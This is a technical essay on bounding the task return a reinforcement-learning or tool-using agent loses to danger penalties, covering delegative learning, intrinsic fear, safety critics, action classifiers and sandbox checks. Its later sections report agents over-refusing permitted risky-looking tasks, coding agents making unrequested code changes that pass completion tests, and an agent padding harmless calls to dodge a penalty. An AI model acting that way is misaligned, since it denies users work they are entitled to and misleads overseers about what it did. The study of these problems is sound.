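An agent without a model, data or help can't be sure of avoiding an irreversible mistake. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 per step forever and the other leads to a state that earns nothing forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. However it chooses its first action, in one of the two possible worlds it loses on average at least about half of the achievable return. More trial and error doesn't help, because the agent can't recover from the wrong action.

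Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent hand individual decisions to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the dynamics and the advisor's behavior. One of them has to be true. In every state, the advisor must

- take only actions that don't reduce the return achievable in the long run;
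- take an optimal action with a probability above some p, which can be small.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not dropped. If so, the action is safe, since the advisor never takes a fatal one. Otherwise the agent delegates the decision to the advisor and updates its beliefs. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable and picks a new one to follow at regular intervals.

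For γ close enough to 1, the average return lost relative to the best policy, including losses during learning, is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A) · (B + 1) · (1 − γ)]^¼

A is the number of actions, B measures how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. The loss goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so an agent that plans far enough ahead does almost as well as one that knew the dynamics from the start. It can also do much better than its advisor, who may choose the optimal action only rarely.

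However, the bound is small only at planning horizons far longer than practical ones. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, p = 0.1, B = 5 and, for illustration, C = 1, the bound is about 37 at γ = 0.99. It falls below 1 only when the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 190 million steps. Halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long.

The conditions on the advisor also exclude some of the most important cases. If a catastrophe is already approaching, every delay loses long-run value, so an advisor who meets the first condition must already know how to stop it. Kosoy's framework extends to advisors who don't. The extension divides states into safe ones, where someone has averted the catastrophe, and dangerous ones, where it may strike with a probability of about q per step. There are also corrupt states, which the agent has to avoid. The advisor has to meet the original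 standard only in safe states and may make fatal mistakes at a rate of about q in dangerous ones. If the best policy takes τ steps on average to reach safety, the agent's loss is of order

max(q/(1 − γ), 1) · [τ(1 − γ)]^¼ + τq

The last term is roughly the chance that the catastrophe happens before even the best policy can prevent it. The first term is the loss from learning, which is small only if catastrophes are rare enough for the planning horizon. With τ = 16 and a horizon of 100 million steps, q has to be well below 5 × 10⁻⁷, even ignoring unknown constants.

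Suppose such an agent faces a catastrophe that only the right n-digit binary code can avert, and confirming a wrong code is fatal. The advisor can recognize the right code once someone has entered it, but would need about 2ⁿ steps to find it unaided and would almost certainly fail. The agent has a short list of candidates and can enter each one to see whether the advisor confirms it. If q = n⁻⁵ and the horizon is n⁶ steps, the agent's loss shrinks as n^(−¼). A loss on the order of 0.1 requires n to be about 10,000 and the horizon about 10²⁴ steps.

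Both results require the true environment to be on the agent's list. To write that list for a real system, a designer would already need to know a lot about its dynamics. Kosoy's 2019 analysis also covers only finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm needs settings chosen in advance for a particular γ.

Later work removes some of these limits. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can gradually stop asking if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if there were no risk of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to task return in environments with infinitely many states. Its agent doesn't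 need a list of possible environments, but it does need a similarity measure to judge when experience in one state carries over to another.

In return, the guarantee is weaker. The 2025 result compares the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor earns little, the agent may too. When states have n dimensions, the average loss over T steps falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow for large n. With 10 dimensions, a tenfold reduction takes 10²² times as many steps. None of these theorems covers an agent that trains a neural network with a danger penalty and asks a person for help when the network's predictions seem uncertain. Its designers would still have to show that the agent asks for help before every irreversible mistake it would otherwise make, and that the person who answers never makes one.

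## Comparing the bounds with losses measured in experiments

Most experiments report how much reward the trained agents earned and how often they failed. They rarely report the quantities in the bounds, such as how often the best policy enters the danger zone. Comparing a measured loss with a bound therefore usually takes extra calculation.

### The intrinsic fear experiments

Lipton and colleagues compared ordinary deep Q-networks with networks that also had a danger penalty. Their results date from 2018 or earlier.

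| Environment | λ | Fear radius | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 40 | 5 | Penalized agents stopped dying within 14 runs; ordinary agents kept dying |
| Cart-Pole | not stated | 20 | Penalized agents did far better; ordinary agents kept failing at a steady rate |
| Seaquest | 0.5 | 5 | Higher reward, similar number of lives lost |
| Asteroids | 0.5 | 5 | Higher reward, fewer lives lost |
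| Freeway | 0.5 | 5 | Ordinary agents scored nothing in the time allowed; penalized agents learned to play |

They also tried replaying stored catastrophes more often during training, but this did no better than the ordinary network. They didn't measure ε or compare any loss with λε.

We can estimate ε from the rules of Adventure Seeker. Each move of 0.01 includes random noise of about the same size, and the reward equals the player's height, from 0 to 1. The best policy goes uphill below some turning point and downhill above it. Raising the turning point by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the reward per step but multiplies the chance of falling by about e², or 7.4. By a rough calculation, the best turning point at γ = 0.99 is near 0.946, where the player falls about once in 20,000 steps.

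Near that turning point, noise pushes the player into the danger zone, which begins at about 0.95, on more than a third of its steps. Episodes start lower on the hill, so accounting for the climb reduces ε to about 0.24. At λ = 40, λε is therefore about 10, which is ten times the maximum possible loss of return.

In Cart-Pole, the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Always pushing the same way topples the pole in about ten steps. With a radius of 20, the formal definition therefore makes every state dangerous, so ε = 1 and the bound is λ. The learned danger model's output was lower, often between 0.1 and 0.5 on the more successful runs. If it averaged 0.3 along the best policy's path, the alarm-rate bound would be 0.3λ, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3.3. The real loss could still be zero, because every policy that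 never drops the pole earns the maximum.

At λ = 0.5, the value used for the Atari games, λε can't exceed 0.5 per step. That limit alone is too loose to be informative, because points in these games are sparse. In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it gets all the way across a busy road. If a good policy averages 0.02 points per step, the bound is informative only if that policy spends less than 4% of its steps in the danger zone, which seems unlikely when the chicken has to move through traffic to score.

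### Why a penalized agent can earn more

With an exact optimum in both cases, a penalty can never raise task return. The experiments compare what training actually reached:

ordinary agent's return − penalized agent's return = cost of the penalty + shortfall of penalized training − shortfall of ordinary training

Suppose the penalty lowers the optimal task return by 0.05, penalized training falls 0.10 short of its own optimum, and ordinary training falls 0.50 short of its optimum. λε limits only the 0.05, while the measured loss is −0.35, meaning the penalized agent gets 0.35 more return than the ordinary one.

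In Freeway, the ordinary agent earned no return. The penalty helped because it gave the agent feedback long before its first successful crossing. In Adventure Seeker, the penalty also kept the network from forgetting the danger at the edge of the hill. Higher measured returns are therefore compatible with the theorem, but we can't use them to judge how tight the bound is.

### The Conservative Safety Critics experiments

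Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks:

- A point agent and a car each had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. They died after spending 25 steps in traps.
- A robot arm pushed a block to a goal. In one task it failed if the block toppled, and in another if the block left a marked area.
- A four-legged robot earned reward for walking fast and failed if it fell. Every method started from a controller that could already keep it standing.

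The experiments compared CSC with four methods. The first was an ordinary policy-gradient agent, and the second was the same agent with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure. The third, constrained policy optimization, limits expected costs at each update. The fourth used an ensemble of 20 safety critics without CSC's deliberate exaggeration. Each method ran with four random seeds. The main plots use a budget of χ = 0.03, but the caption of the full set of plots in the appendix gives 0.05.

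CSC failed much less often during training than the other methods, and its task reward was comparable or better. Constrained policy optimization and the ensemble also got close to zero failures, but later. CSC's reward roughly matched the unconstrained agent's, so its measured loss was about zero or negative. As with intrinsic fear, that figure combines the return given up for safety with differences in how well each agent learned.

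Stricter budgets led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Even with a budget of zero, agents failed quite a few times early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to an inaccurate critic. They report that average failures dropped below the budget after about 500 episodes, but this can't be literally true for a budget of zero, since a failure rate can't be negative.

The paper describes these results as agreeing with its theorems, but it compares only the direction of the effect, not the measured losses with computed bounds. Performance was also nearly the same at α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which fits the theory poorly because α sets how much the critic exaggerates, and that strongly affects both bounds.

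Using a fixed penalty of 10 for all five tasks is also a weak test of penalties in general, because it can't show what a well-chosen penalty would achieve. Under the threshold formula of Massiani and colleagues, a penalty of 10 is large enough at γ = 0.99 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and failure follows a loss of control within seven steps.

### Reward and safety on current benchmarks

Most recent studies limit the total cost an agent may incur per episode for things like touching a hazard or speeding. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe-learning methods and one unconstrained method on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, usually with ten seeds, and counted as safe if its average cost stayed below 25. The table shows five of the methods. A method "wins" a task if it earns the most reward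 among the safe methods.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks safe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with costs subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with an adjustable multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| FOCOPS, which limits each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| P3O, which penalizes costs above the limit | 8 | 71% |

The unconstrained agent's two wins are cases where it met the safety limit anyway, so safety required no loss of return there. The agent that was safe most often rarely earned high rewards. When penalties were simply subtracted from the reward, the share of safe tasks fell from 88% at the easiest level to 25% at the hardest, as one would expect when a fixed penalty replaces a limit.

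The loss in task return from safety constraints can be small. In one sample episode with scattered hazards, an unconstrained agent went through them and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with a method that switches between raising reward and reducing constraint violations went around most of the hazards and reached 31, a loss of 6%.

But differences in training can easily hide a loss of that size. On a block-pushing task, lowering a training setting unrelated to safety, the limit on how far the policy can change in one update, raised the reward of three safe-learning methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the 95% confidence interval for an average score was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five, so four seeds, as in the CSC experiments, would usually be too few to detect a 10% loss.

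Other studies report much larger losses. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains agents to infer what is unsafe from an expert's behavior. In one comparison on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, two existing methods cut the safety cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the unconstrained agent's reward. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues made a navigation task harder by ending the episode at any collision. Their learned penalty led to far fewer failures than three other methods, but also to lower returns. Neither result shows how much of the loss was necessary for safety and how much came from excessive caution or poor training.

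*SGPC* (2026) tests its agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at cost limits of 25, 15 and 5. If training came close to the optimum at each limit, the change in return divided by the change in the limit would estimate the Lagrange multiplier. One could then compare this estimate with the bound that Ding and colleagues derive from a known safe policy. These benchmark studies report rewards and costs but don't compare the losses with such a bound.

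### Fear-regularized driving

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a danger penalty to driving. Its system, SAGE, predicts the next few moments with an ensemble of learned models. SAGE's fear signal F is a weighted average of the predicted probability of a safety violation and the models' uncertainty. Training subtracts λF from the value of each state and adjusts λ to keep the average of F within a target.

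When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the agent later imitates the expert's actions. The threshold is lower where the models have recently predicted badly, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations.

A safety violation ends the episode with a penalty of

c* = (r_max − r_min)/(γᴴ(1 − γ)) + λ/γᴴ − r_max/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and H is the longest time from losing control to a violation. The rule extends the one by Thomas and colleagues with a term for fear. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 5 and λ = 1, c* is about 6.2.

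Hu and colleagues conclude that a violation is then always worth less than staying safe, but their derivation subtracts the fear penalty only once, while training subtracts it on every step. A safe but unfamiliar road with no reward and an average fear of 0.1 would have a total value of about −10. A crash after five steps of full reward and no fear would be worth about −1, so the agent would choose to crash. For the conclusion to hold even when fear is 1 on every safe step, c* would have to be about 110.

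The researchers tested SAGE in four settings. In the largest, agents drove through scenarios based on logged Waymo traffic. The researchers altered some of these scenarios to make other vehicles more dangerous. The table gives averages over five seeds on 100 test scenarios. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and FNI-RL is an earlier method with a fear signal.

| Method | Success, normal | Collisions, normal | Success, altered | Collisions, altered |
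|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

SAGE drove about 5% slower than SAC in both cases, which is the closest these results come to showing a loss of task return. In a second test, the agents switched to a new route after 1,000 episodes, and SAGE's performance dropped less and recovered faster than the others'. It also learned steadily in a simulated scene where a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked truck. On a real wheeled robot, it reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 47 for SAC and 70 for a method that learns from expert corrections.

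It isn't clear how much of this comes from the fear penalty, because SAGE also had the expert. In the route test, the expert for the new route was a policy already trained on that route. Isolating the penalty would require comparing two agents with the same expert, one with λ = 0 and the other with λ > 0. The study also doesn't compare measured losses with a theoretical bound.

### An experiment that would test the bounds

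Testing the bounds directly requires an environment small enough to solve exactly. Researchers would compute the best policy's return and how often it visits dangerous states. They would then solve the penalized problem for a range of λ values and false-alarm rates, and compare the true loss with the bound in each case. The true loss can't exceed a proved bound, but the gap between them shows how loose the bound is. Researchers would then train an agent in the same environment to measure separately how far its return falls short of the exact solution's.

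No published experiment seems to do all of this, though several do part of it:

- In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve a four-state chain exactly while varying the penalty and the randomness of the moves. They compare the penalty with a theoretical threshold, but they plot failure rates and computing time instead of return loss. In the version without randomness, the unsafe ending is one step away and the safe one two, at a cost of 1 per step. The return loss is therefore 1 once the penalty exceeds 2, and a larger penalty doesn't increase it.
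- *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares its agent with the exact optimum on an 8 × 8 grid. In the first round of training, the agent earned more than the best permitted policy, probably because it broke the constraint, so its loss was negative.
- *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) trains agents on a grid with five fixed penalties. Sizes of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 was close to no penalty at all. This fits the theory that a penalty above the threshold can grow without reducing return, but the agents were trained, not solved exactly.

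The Adventure Seeker calculation can serve as a small version of the missing experiment. The table below compares an exact danger model, which raises the alarm at heights of 0.95 and above, with one that raises it at 0.90 and above. The second model's alarms between 0.90 and 0.95 are all false, and they occur on more than 40% of the best policy's discounted steps. All values are approximate and assume γ = 0.99 and an agent that finds the best penalized policy.

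| λ | Loss, exact model | λε | Loss, early alarm | λ × alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.06 | 27 |

The loss hardly changes as λ grows, because the agent only has to turn back a little earlier to avoid nearly all the penalties. At λ = 40, λε is more than 300 times the real loss.

A better reference policy removes most of this gap. A player that turns back at 0.90 almost never sets off the exact model, and with this player as the reference, the bound at λ = 40 is about 0.03. For the early alarm, a reference player that turns back at 0.85 gives a bound of about 0.07. Both bounds are close to the measured losses, and anyone who knows the rules of the game could have computed them before training.

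This calculation leaves out learning, and its false alarms all fall in one band of the hill. A full experiment would also test false alarms scattered at random and false alarms on routes the agent needs. It would train networks at each setting, with enough seeds to detect a loss of a few hundredths.

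## Working out and checking a bound for a tool-using agent

A language-model agent that runs commands and edits files works in an environment far too complex to solve exactly. Its developers can still bound the task return lost to a harm penalty, because the inequality that holds for any reference policy requires only the average penalty that the chosen reference policy would incur.

In this section, an episode is one task, and return is the average score per episode instead of per step. Many tool-using agents are also trained on per-episode rewards. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, computes the reward once for each complete run.

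### The procedure

1. Choose a reference policy and save it, along with its instructions and tools. The natural choice is the agent as it was before training with the penalty.
2. Rescale the task reward so that the worst score is 0 and the best is 1, and divide λ by the same range. If an agent gets −1 for failing and 1 for succeeding, a λ of 1 becomes 0.5.
3. Freeze the danger model. Run the reference policy on new tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where commands can't do lasting damage, and average the danger model's output.
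4. Multiply the average by λ.
5. Add a margin for sampling error.
6. Compare the result with the reference policy's own return, which is the most that the trained agent could lose relative to it.
7. Repeat with other reference policies and other values of λ.

The danger model should score each command before it runs, not just the state of the computer, since a single command can cause a disaster from almost any state.

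### One penalty per episode or one per command

In an episode, an agent may make dozens of tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. The average in step 3 has to use the same penalty as training, and the choice of penalty makes a large difference.

Suppose an agent makes 25 calls per episode on average and never more than 50. The danger model flags 0.4% of the calls, so at most 10% of episodes contain a flag. The table shows the bound at λ = 0.5 after 1,000 test episodes.

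| What training subtracts | Average penalty | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ times the share of calls flagged | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| λ once, if any call is flagged | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| λ for every flagged call | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Penalizing every flagged call makes the bound vacuous, even though the average penalty is only 0.05. A single episode could contain 50 flags, so the margin has to be 50 times as wide. Penalizing the share of calls that are flagged gives the smallest bound, but the agent can then reduce the penalty for a dangerous command by adding harmless ones. The calculations below apply λ once per episode.

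### The confidence margin

Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin for any score between 0 and 1. With n independent episodes and 95% confidence,

true average ≤ measured average + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 1,000 episodes the square root is 0.039, so the margin adds 0.039λ to the bound. If the danger model flags none of the 1,000 episodes, a much smaller limit applies. A policy flagged in 0.3% of episodes would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a flag, so with 95% confidence the true share of flagged episodes is below 0.3%.

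| λ | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Whole bound if no episode has a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 1.55 | 0.12 |

At λ = 40, reducing the Hoeffding margin to 0.05 would take about 960,000 episodes, but if no episodes are flagged, about 2,400 would bring the whole bound down to 0.05. When the penalty is large, bounding the lost return is therefore practical only if the reference policy almost never sets off the danger model.

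A danger model that outputs probabilities never gives exactly zero, so developers can choose a low cutoff in advance, such as 0.001, instead of requiring a score of zero. If no episode's penalty score exceeds the cutoff, the upper limit on the average score rises only from 0.3% to 0.4%.

The episodes have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks count as only 100 samples, because the same task may set off the same alarm every time. The margin is then 0.12λ. Individual calls within an episode don't count as separate samples either.

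Trying several reference policies and keeping the best result requires a correction to the confidence level. With five references, each limit must hold with 99% confidence for all five to hold together with 95% confidence, which raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.039λ to 0.048λ. Trying several values of λ requires no correction, since they all multiply the same measured average.

### How often risk predictors are wrong about agents

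Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks a coding agent's commands before they run. A fast first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%.

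Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used tasks that deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions and let through 115 of the 142 unacceptable ones.

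| Test | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, real use | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages, real use | 0.4% | 17% |
| Later version, dangerous commands | not measured | 11% |
| Whole system, ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The false-alarm rate is about 50 times higher on the ambiguous tasks than in ordinary use. It also depends on whether one counts actions that skip the classifier, such as file edits inside the project. Excluding them raises the rate on the ambiguous tasks from 19.8% to 31.9%. As before, missed dangers don't raise the bound on return.

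Many papers report only accuracy, which combines false alarms and misses and so can't replace the measurement in step 3. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check agents' actions one at a time, with 95.7% accuracy on one benchmark and 73.8% on another. They also found that some existing guard models block too many harmless actions while others miss too many dangerous ones, so two models with the same accuracy could lead to very different bounds.

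### A full calculation

Suppose developers want to add a harm penalty to an agent that operates a desktop computer. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained several versions of such an agent and tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Two of these versions can serve as references: a capable agent trained only on examples of completing tasks, and a cautious agent also trained on many examples of refusing.

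| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agent's return | 0.490 | Kang and colleagues |
| Cautious agent's return | 0.432 | Kang and colleagues |
| False alarms per call | 0.4% | Anthropic, for a coding agent |
| Calls per episode | 25 | assumed |
| Capable agent's episodes with a flag | 100 of 1,000 | assumed, from the two rows above |
| Cautious agent's episodes with a flag | 0 of 1,000 | assumed |

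The calculation also assumes that a classifier for coding agents would be equally accurate on desktop tasks, and that the capable agent makes no dangerous calls, since such calls would add more flags. The figure of 100 in 1,000 is at least plausible. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of sessions included a blocked action at one company that uses Anthropic's classifier. That share includes correct blocks, which also count toward the alarm rate.

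With two reference agents, each limit needs 97.5% confidence. The true share of episodes with a flag is then at most 14.3% for the capable agent and 0.37% for the cautious one. Both columns of bounds below limit the loss relative to the capable agent, so the cautious agent's column includes the 0.058 by which it falls short of the capable agent.

| λ | Bound using the capable agent | Bound using the cautious agent |
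|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 5.7 | 0.21 |

The return at stake is 0.49, so the bound from the capable agent is informative only up to λ ≈ 3.4, while the bound from the cautious agent is still informative at λ = 40. This column treats the two completion rates as exact. Estimating the gap between them from 1,000 tasks that both agents attempt would add between 0.08 and 0.09 to the bound, because the difference in score on a single task can range from −1 to 1.

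The false-alarm rate matters even more than the choice of reference at small λ. With the classifier's first stage alone, 89% of the capable agent's episodes would contain a flag if the errors were independent. The agent's bound at λ = 0.5 would then be 0.47, barely below the 0.49 at stake. With the false-alarm rate from the ambiguous tasks, nearly every episode would contain a flag, and the bound would be 0.5, which is vacuous because it exceeds the 0.49 at stake.

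### How much task performance agents have lost

Measured losses help show what a bound of 0.07 would rule out. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned a small model on AgentAlign, a dataset that mixes refusals of harmful requests with examples of ordinary tool use. The model became much safer, but it also learned to refuse or avoid tool calls.

| Safety measure | Task test | Change in score |
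|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AgentAlign (Sun and colleagues) | BFCL Multi-Turn | 64% to 17% |
| Fine-tuning on AgentAlign (Sun and colleagues) | API-Bank | 86% to 65% |
| Refusals and examples of avoiding hazards (Kang and colleagues) | OSWorld | 49.0% to 49.7% |
| Extra refusals in place of those examples (Kang and colleagues) | OSWorld | 49.0% to 43.2% |
| StepGuard checks each action (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 2.8 points lower on average |

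The original AgentAlign paper reported little loss, but Sun and colleagues say it used easier tasks. Their own tests required exact sequences of tool calls.

Kang and colleagues found that the kind of safety example matters as much as the number. Their examples of avoiding hazards showed the agent getting past a fake login page or a deceptive pop-up and then finishing the task. Replacing these with more examples of refusals lowered task success by 6.5 points and barely changed how often the agent avoided attacks.

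None of the measures in the table is a reinforcement-learning penalty, so the inequality doesn't apply to these agents. *SafeSearch* (2025) comes closer because it trained search agents with a reward for safe queries and a penalty for unsafe ones. These agents produced over 90% fewer harmful outputs than an agent trained only to be useful, with comparable question-answering performance. Changing the weight on this query reward made little difference.

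### When the sandbox differs from deployment

The bound applies to the tasks and conditions in the sandbox. When the tasks changed, the same classifier's false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 19.8%.

Session length can also affect how safely an agent behaves. Sun and colleagues gave agents up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. One small model handled 44% of the harmful requests safely when they came first and 72% when they came after 20 tasks. If a sandbox starts every task in a fresh session, its estimate of how often the agent sets off the danger model may therefore be wrong for long sessions.

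To check for such differences, developers can run the frozen danger model on logs of the reference policy in real use. If the share of flagged episodes is above the sandbox's upper limit, the bound is too low for deployment. The logs need to come from the reference policy because the trained agent is supposed to be flagged less often.

### When training optimizes something else

The inequality compares two policies under the same danger model. If developers retrain that model while the agent is learning, the final agent may be adapted to a penalty that no longer exists. A change in the reference policy's alarm rate from one version of the model to the next is a sign of this problem. Developers can check for it with little extra work by storing the 1,000 test episodes and scoring them again with each version, provided they keep those episodes out of the danger model's training data. After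 the last retraining, they should freeze the model and continue training the agent against it.

Training may also stop short of the best policy, but the bound holds whenever the trained agent's penalized return is at least as high as the reference policy's. In the example at λ = 0.5, the capable agent has a penalized return of 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44. A trained agent that completes 40% of tasks with no flags has a penalized return of 0.40, which is at least 0.04 below the best achievable, and its loss of 0.09 exceeds the bound of 0.07. An agent that completes 45% of tasks with flags in 1% of episodes has a penalized return of 0.445, which is higher than the capable agent's, and its loss of 0.04 is within the bound.

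If training also penalizes KL divergence from the starting policy, the reference policy's KL penalty has to be added to the bound. This penalty is zero when the reference is the starting policy.

The λ in the settings may also differ from the effective λ in training. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The standard version subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the attempts succeed and one is flagged, the division cancels λ, so a penalty of 0.01 discourages the flagged attempt as strongly as a penalty of 40.

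In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) found a similar effect in a chat model that handles images and text. The multiplier on predicted harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 during training, but harm didn't fall. Han's remedies are to leave out the division or to standardize the reward and the penalty separately before weighting them. Only the first remedy preserves the objective that the bound assumes, because separate standardization changes the relative weight of reward and penalty.

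Han also found that a scorer can rank responses well even when its average score is far from the true rate. On harmless requests, one scorer gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. If a danger model had the same bias of 0.16 and training subtracted λ times its raw output, the bias alone would add 0.08 to the bound at λ = 0.5 and 6.4 at λ = 40.

### When the reference policy is poor

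A small loss relative to a bad agent guarantees little. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents that appeared to complete their tasks but also made changes nobody had asked for. Depending on the agent and task, they made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases, and the usual tests of task completion didn't detect them.

If the task reward ignores such changes, the reference policy's return is misleadingly high, and the trained agent can match it while making the same changes. If the danger model flags the changes, the bound rises. With λ = 0.5 and 1,000 test episodes, flags in 59% of episodes would give a bound of 0.31.

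Developers can check for this problem by having people review a sample of the reference policy's successful episodes. They can also compare the reference policy's return with what other agents or skilled people achieve on the same tasks. If they find a better policy, they can use it as the reference without changing the trained agent.

### When the agent refuses or stalls

An agent that refuses every task has a penalized return of 0, like the delivery agent when it stands still. If the reference policy has a penalized return above 0, training that produces such an agent has fallen short of the reference policy. This assumes that training includes the task reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), chat models trained only to lower a judge's estimate of harm became less helpful, and adding a reward for helpfulness restored most of the lost helpfulness.

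Refusing only some tasks is harder to detect. Suppose 10% of tasks look risky but are permitted, and the capable agent completes 49% of them. A trained agent that refuses them all lowers its average return by only 0.049, which is within the bound of 0.07.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, show how common this pattern is. They built four versions of each task from the same tools and workflow, varying how risky the task looked and whether the agent was allowed to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 37.1% of these permitted tasks, and an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%, so most of the ordinary version's failures seem to come from caution, not a lack of skill. But the uncensored version blocked only 66.4% of the routine-looking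 forbidden actions, while the ordinary version blocked 97.4%.

Yang, Mi and colleagues separate excessive caution from ordinary failure by examining the whole record of an episode. They count a failure as over-refusal only if a safe way to finish still existed and the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary action. Developers can apply the same test to a penalized agent, and should count episodes that run out of time separately.

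They can also calculate the bound for each type of task if the agent can recognize the type and could follow the reference policy on it without changing what it does elsewhere. If the danger model flags nearly every episode of the risky-looking tasks, the bound for those tasks at λ = 0.5 is about 0.5. That exceeds the 0.49 at stake, so refusing them all may be optimal under the penalty.

Any shortfall in training can also be concentrated in one type of task. If the average shortfall is 0.02 and a type makes up 10% of the tasks, the shortfall on that type could be as large as 0.2.

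### What to disclose with a bound

Anyone who publishes such a bound should give readers enough information to recalculate it:

- the reference policy's version, instructions, tools and return, with any known faults such as unrequested changes;
- the range of the task reward before scaling, and λ before and after scaling;
- the danger model's version and cutoff, and whether training charges per call, per episode or for the share of calls;
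- the number of independent tasks, how the developers chose them, and how the sandbox differs from real use;
- the reference policy's measured alarm rate, the method behind the confidence margin, and the number of references tried;
- the bound and the return at stake, side by side, for all tasks together and for each important type;
- the return and alarm rate of the trained agent under the same frozen danger model;
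- any retraining of the danger model, changes to λ during training, reward standardization or KL charge;
- the shares of failed episodes that ended in a refusal, a timeout or a wrong result;
- the danger model's miss rate, with the number and kind of cases behind it.
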